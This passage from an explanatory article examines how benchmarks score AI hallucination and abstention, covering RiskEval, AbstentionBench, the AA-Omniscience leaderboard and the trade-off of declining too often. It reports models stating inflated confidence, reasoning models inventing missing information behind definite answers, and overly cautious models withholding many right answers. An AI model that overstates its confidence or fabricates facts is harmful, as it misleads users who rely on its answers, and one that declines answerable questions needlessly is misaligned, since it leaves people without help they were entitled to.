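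- **A good test of hallucination would be enough.** Such tests exist, but hundreds of accuracy tests outweigh them.
- **Any penalty is arbitrary.** The ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies with the question and the user. Stating the target at least lets everyone grade objectively, even if someone picked the number at random.
- **Right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories.** Kalai and colleagues accept this, since some errors are worse than others and a biography can contain several. They argue that three categories are still better than two.

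The fourth reply is the weakest. A stated target makes the scoring fair to the models, but the ranking still depends on which targets the benchmark uses, so a hospital would learn little from a leaderboard with a target of 50%.

### How models respond to a stated penalty

The proposal also assumes that models can follow the instruction. As described in the section on training, Wang and colleagues found in their RiskEval experiment that ten models from 2025 hardly changed how often they abstained when the stated penalty rose to 100 points. The models' stated confidence also stayed about the same at every penalty, as it should, because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. The failure was in how the models decided whether to answer, which should have changed with the penalty.

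Wang and colleagues checked how often each decision matched what Chow's rule implies for the model's stated confidence. Agreement was high for penalties of up to 5, but at higher penalties it dropped sharply on the two harder tests, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, agreement ranged from 12% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

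High agreement is not necessarily good, because a model that is always overconfident and always answers also has high agreement. Wang and colleagues' measure of regret has the same weakness, because it assumes that the stated confidence is correct. It is the distance between that confidence and the threshold whenever the model makes the wrong decision. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret, 0.03, with an average stated confidence of 94%, but its adjusted score was −0.79. GPT-5-nano had the highest regret, 0.37, partly because its average stated confidence was lower, at 51%. When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to that confidence themselves, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, the largest gain of any model.

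A developer who wants an assistant to respect a stated target could therefore apply the threshold outside the model. Agreement among repeated answers may be a better score to use than stated confidence. When Wei and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times, the frequency of o1-preview's most common answer roughly matched how often such answers were correct. The models' stated confidence was consistently too high.

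Training may eventually make the outside threshold unnecessary. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents RLEC, a method that trains a model to adjust its decisions to a confidence target in the prompt. Explicit Risk Thresholding, an earlier method, had the same aim, but models trained with it did not learn to change their behavior with the target.

### Questions that nobody should answer

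Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so the test can't measure whether a model recognizes unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* tests this with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Its developers, at Meta, reviewed 82 existing datasets and grouped those they kept into six situations: the answer is unknown, the question has a false premise, the model's information may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a key fact, or the user's intention is unclear. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the developers deleted the information that came before the final question in ordinary exam problems.

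The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Recall does not penalize declining answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. *AbstentionBench* therefore also reports precision, the share of a model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Precision was generally high, but it penalizes a model for declining answerable questions it would probably get wrong, even though Chow's rule would often have the model decline them.

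Recall varied from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. Training models to reason before answering reduced abstention by an average of 24%, even in mathematics and science. When the developers let one such model, s1, reason at greater length, its accuracy rose but its recall stayed the same or fell. The written reasoning often included doubts, but the final answer was definite. In some cases the model had invented the missing information.

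The developers compared versions of Tülu 3, an open model, saved after each stage of its training. Recall fell after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program can verify. The model became less willing to abstain after training that rewarded correctness, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives predicts, although the incentive came from a training reward rather than a public leaderboard.

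A system prompt that described when to abstain increased recall without much loss of precision, so part of the problem is that models don't abstain by default. The tested models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants. The grader, a small Llama model, matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences in scores are unreliable.

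### A leaderboard that penalises errors

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current leaderboard from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, deducts marks for errors. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The main result, the net score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. It runs from −100 to 100 and implies a confidence threshold of 50%.

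When the first version appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored slightly above 0. By autumn 2026 the best score was 54, even after the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The company also keeps some questions private. Scores on the public and private questions were almost identical across 86 models, so there is little sign that models have memorised the public ones.

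Three measures on the same page give different rankings:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy (best setting of each model) | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% | |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

*Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a similar disagreement for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which came first on both the net score and accuracy but 15th on hallucination.

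The hallucination rate here is neither the joint error rate nor the risk. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all the replies that were not correct, meaning wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions together. The published figures imply the following results for two of the models, per 100 questions:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
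| Partial or not attempted | 10 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Share of right and wrong answers that were wrong | 24% | 7% |

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. About three quarters of the model's answers are right, though a reader might take its rate of 69% to mean that most are false.

With this denominator, learning more can also make the rate worse. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 20%, or 10 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, its rate rises to 50%, or 10 out of 20, even though it makes no new errors. A model that already makes some errors can never lower this rate by answering questions it used to decline, even correctly. The rate is useful for spotting models that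 guess a lot, but only alongside accuracy.

### What developers ask for and report

Developers also publish guidance on how their assistants should handle uncertainty. OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior are called the Model Spec, and in September 2025 the company wrote that, under these guidelines, it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. OpenAI also described abstaining as part of humility, one of its core values. Such guidance ranks an error as worse than an abstention but doesn't specify how much worse, and the threshold for answering depends on that difference.

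Some developers report the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score, so the additional wrong answers must have slightly outnumbered the additional right ones. The change makes almost no difference to a user who minds an error as much as they value a right answer, but it makes the model worse for anyone who minds errors more.

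### The cost of declining too often

In one Google test of knowledge, Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. GPT-5 was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted and 55.7% of all questions.

Neither share shows whether a model declined too often, because that depends on the price of an error. Declining a question with a 70% chance of a right answer is a mistake at a threshold of 50% and correct at 90%. But when two models have taken the same test, one can calculate how many right answers the more cautious model gave up for each error it avoided:

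| More cautious model | Compared with | Fewer right answers per 100 | Fewer wrong answers per 100 | Cautious model is better if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | 2 | 49 | 0.04 marks |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 9 | 25 | 0.4 marks |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 17 | 0.5 marks |
| Zhang and colleagues' 5% model | Their 80% model | 67 | 8 | 8.4 marks |

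The first two comparisons use SimpleQA, the third uses Omniscience, and the last is hypothetical. In the three real cases, almost anyone who dislikes errors should prefer the more cautious model. In the last case, the model is too cautious for most purposes, since it withholds about eight right answers for every error it avoids. The differences also reflect how many questions each model can answer correctly, so they don't isolate the effect of declining.

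A more direct test is to make a model answer the questions it declined and count how many it gets right. A tester could do this by running the same benchmark with and without an instruction like Epoch's. If the model gets 10% of the declined questions right, it lost few correct answers by declining. If it gets 60% right, it should have answered many of them, unless errors are very harmful.

The right reject cost depends on what the user does after an abstention. Someone who can check a fact with a quick search loses a few seconds, so a low reject cost and a high confidence threshold make sense. For someone who would otherwise wait a week for a specialist, an answer with a 70% chance of being right may be well worth having. An assistant usually can't tell these users apart.

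### Hedged answers

An assistant can avoid this problem by giving its best answer and saying how sure it is, which lets each user apply their own threshold. If it says there is a 60% chance that a treaty was signed in 1937, a quiz player can use the date and a historian can look it up.

An assistant can also give a less precise answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast the birthday guess "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which is much more likely to be true. They also mention leaving out doubtful details and asking the user a question. Exact probabilities can sound unnatural, as in their example of someone being "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

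Current benchmarks score hedged answers differently. The SimpleQA grader marks a hedged answer as right if it contains the correct fact and no errors, and as wrong if it contradicts the reference answer, however much doubt it expresses. If the true number is 120,000, the grader marks "around 100k" as not attempted. *AbstentionBench* defines abstention to include replies that communicate uncertainty or caveats, so it could count a hedged reply as an abstention where SimpleQA counts the same reply as an attempt. Artificial Analysis has a separate category for partial answers, which neither gain nor lose marks in the net score.

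A hedge helps only if it is accurate and the user takes it into account. In Wang and colleagues' test, for example, GPT-4.1-mini stated far too much confidence, and a user who trusted that confidence would be worse off than one who received no answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that some users ignore warnings of low confidence, and that it may be better to withhold such answers from them. For ordinary questions, a hedged answer is usually more useful than none, provided the developer has checked the stated confidence against labelled questions. When an error could do serious harm, it is safer to withhold answers whose confidence falls below a tested threshold and tell the user where to find a reliable answer.
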